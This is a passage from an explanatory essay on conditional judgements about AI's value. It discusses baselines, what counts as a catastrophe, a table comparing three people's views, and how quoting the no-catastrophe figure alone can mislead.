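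MacAskill's argument doesn't by itself count against AI, because G is measured from the baseline, not from perfection. If humanity would achieve 8% of the best possible future without AI and 10% with safe AI, AI is still an improvement. If it would achieve 12% without AI, perhaps because people would have more time to correct their moral mistakes, G is negative and AI is bad for society even if everyone survives.

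His argument also makes it harder to say what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose that, compared with the baseline, AI has a 10% chance of bringing an excellent future worth +100, an 80% chance of a disappointing one worth +5, and a 10% chance of causing extinction. If we set aside only extinction, the average is about +16. But some people would also call the disappointing future a catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost 95% of the value of the excellent one. If they set that aside too, only the +100 is left. If "catastrophe" includes every great disappointment, the conditional judgement will be very favourable however unlikely the excellent future is.

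### Finding the disagreement, and hiding it

Conditional judgements are most useful when people compare them. Joel and Ines both call AI bad and could sign the same petition against it, while Tomas calls it good.

| Person | Overall | No catastrophe happened | Powerful AI is safe | AI stays weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| Ines | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Tomas | Good | Good | Good | Bad |

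Joel and Ines would start to disagree once safety research succeeded, because he would want to go ahead and she would want to know what would happen to her pupils. Joel and Tomas disagree only about weak AI and the size of the loss from a catastrophe, which Joel puts at 100 and Tomas at 20. Both put the chance of catastrophe from powerful AI at 20%, so they don't need to argue about how likely AI is to escape human control.

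The same exercise becomes misleading when someone quotes the conditional judgement as the overall one. Joel's value for AI is +5.0 if no catastrophe happens and −5.5 with the risk included, so an advertisement that quoted only the +5.0 would misrepresent his overall opinion, even though the number is accurate. Anthropic states on the same page as its forecasts that the model leaves out catastrophic risks, but a headline about an economy 32% larger would probably omit this. A list of AI's dangers without their probabilities can mislead in the opposite direction, because readers may take a description of what could happen as a forecast.

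People can also combine the benefits of one kind of AI with the safety of another. Someone might promise cures for most diseases, which could require powerful AI, and then reassure the audience that AI has killed very few people so far, although that record comes from weaker systems. In the example, this amounts to claiming a gain of 10 with no risk, which would be true of powerful AI only if somebody had already made it safe.
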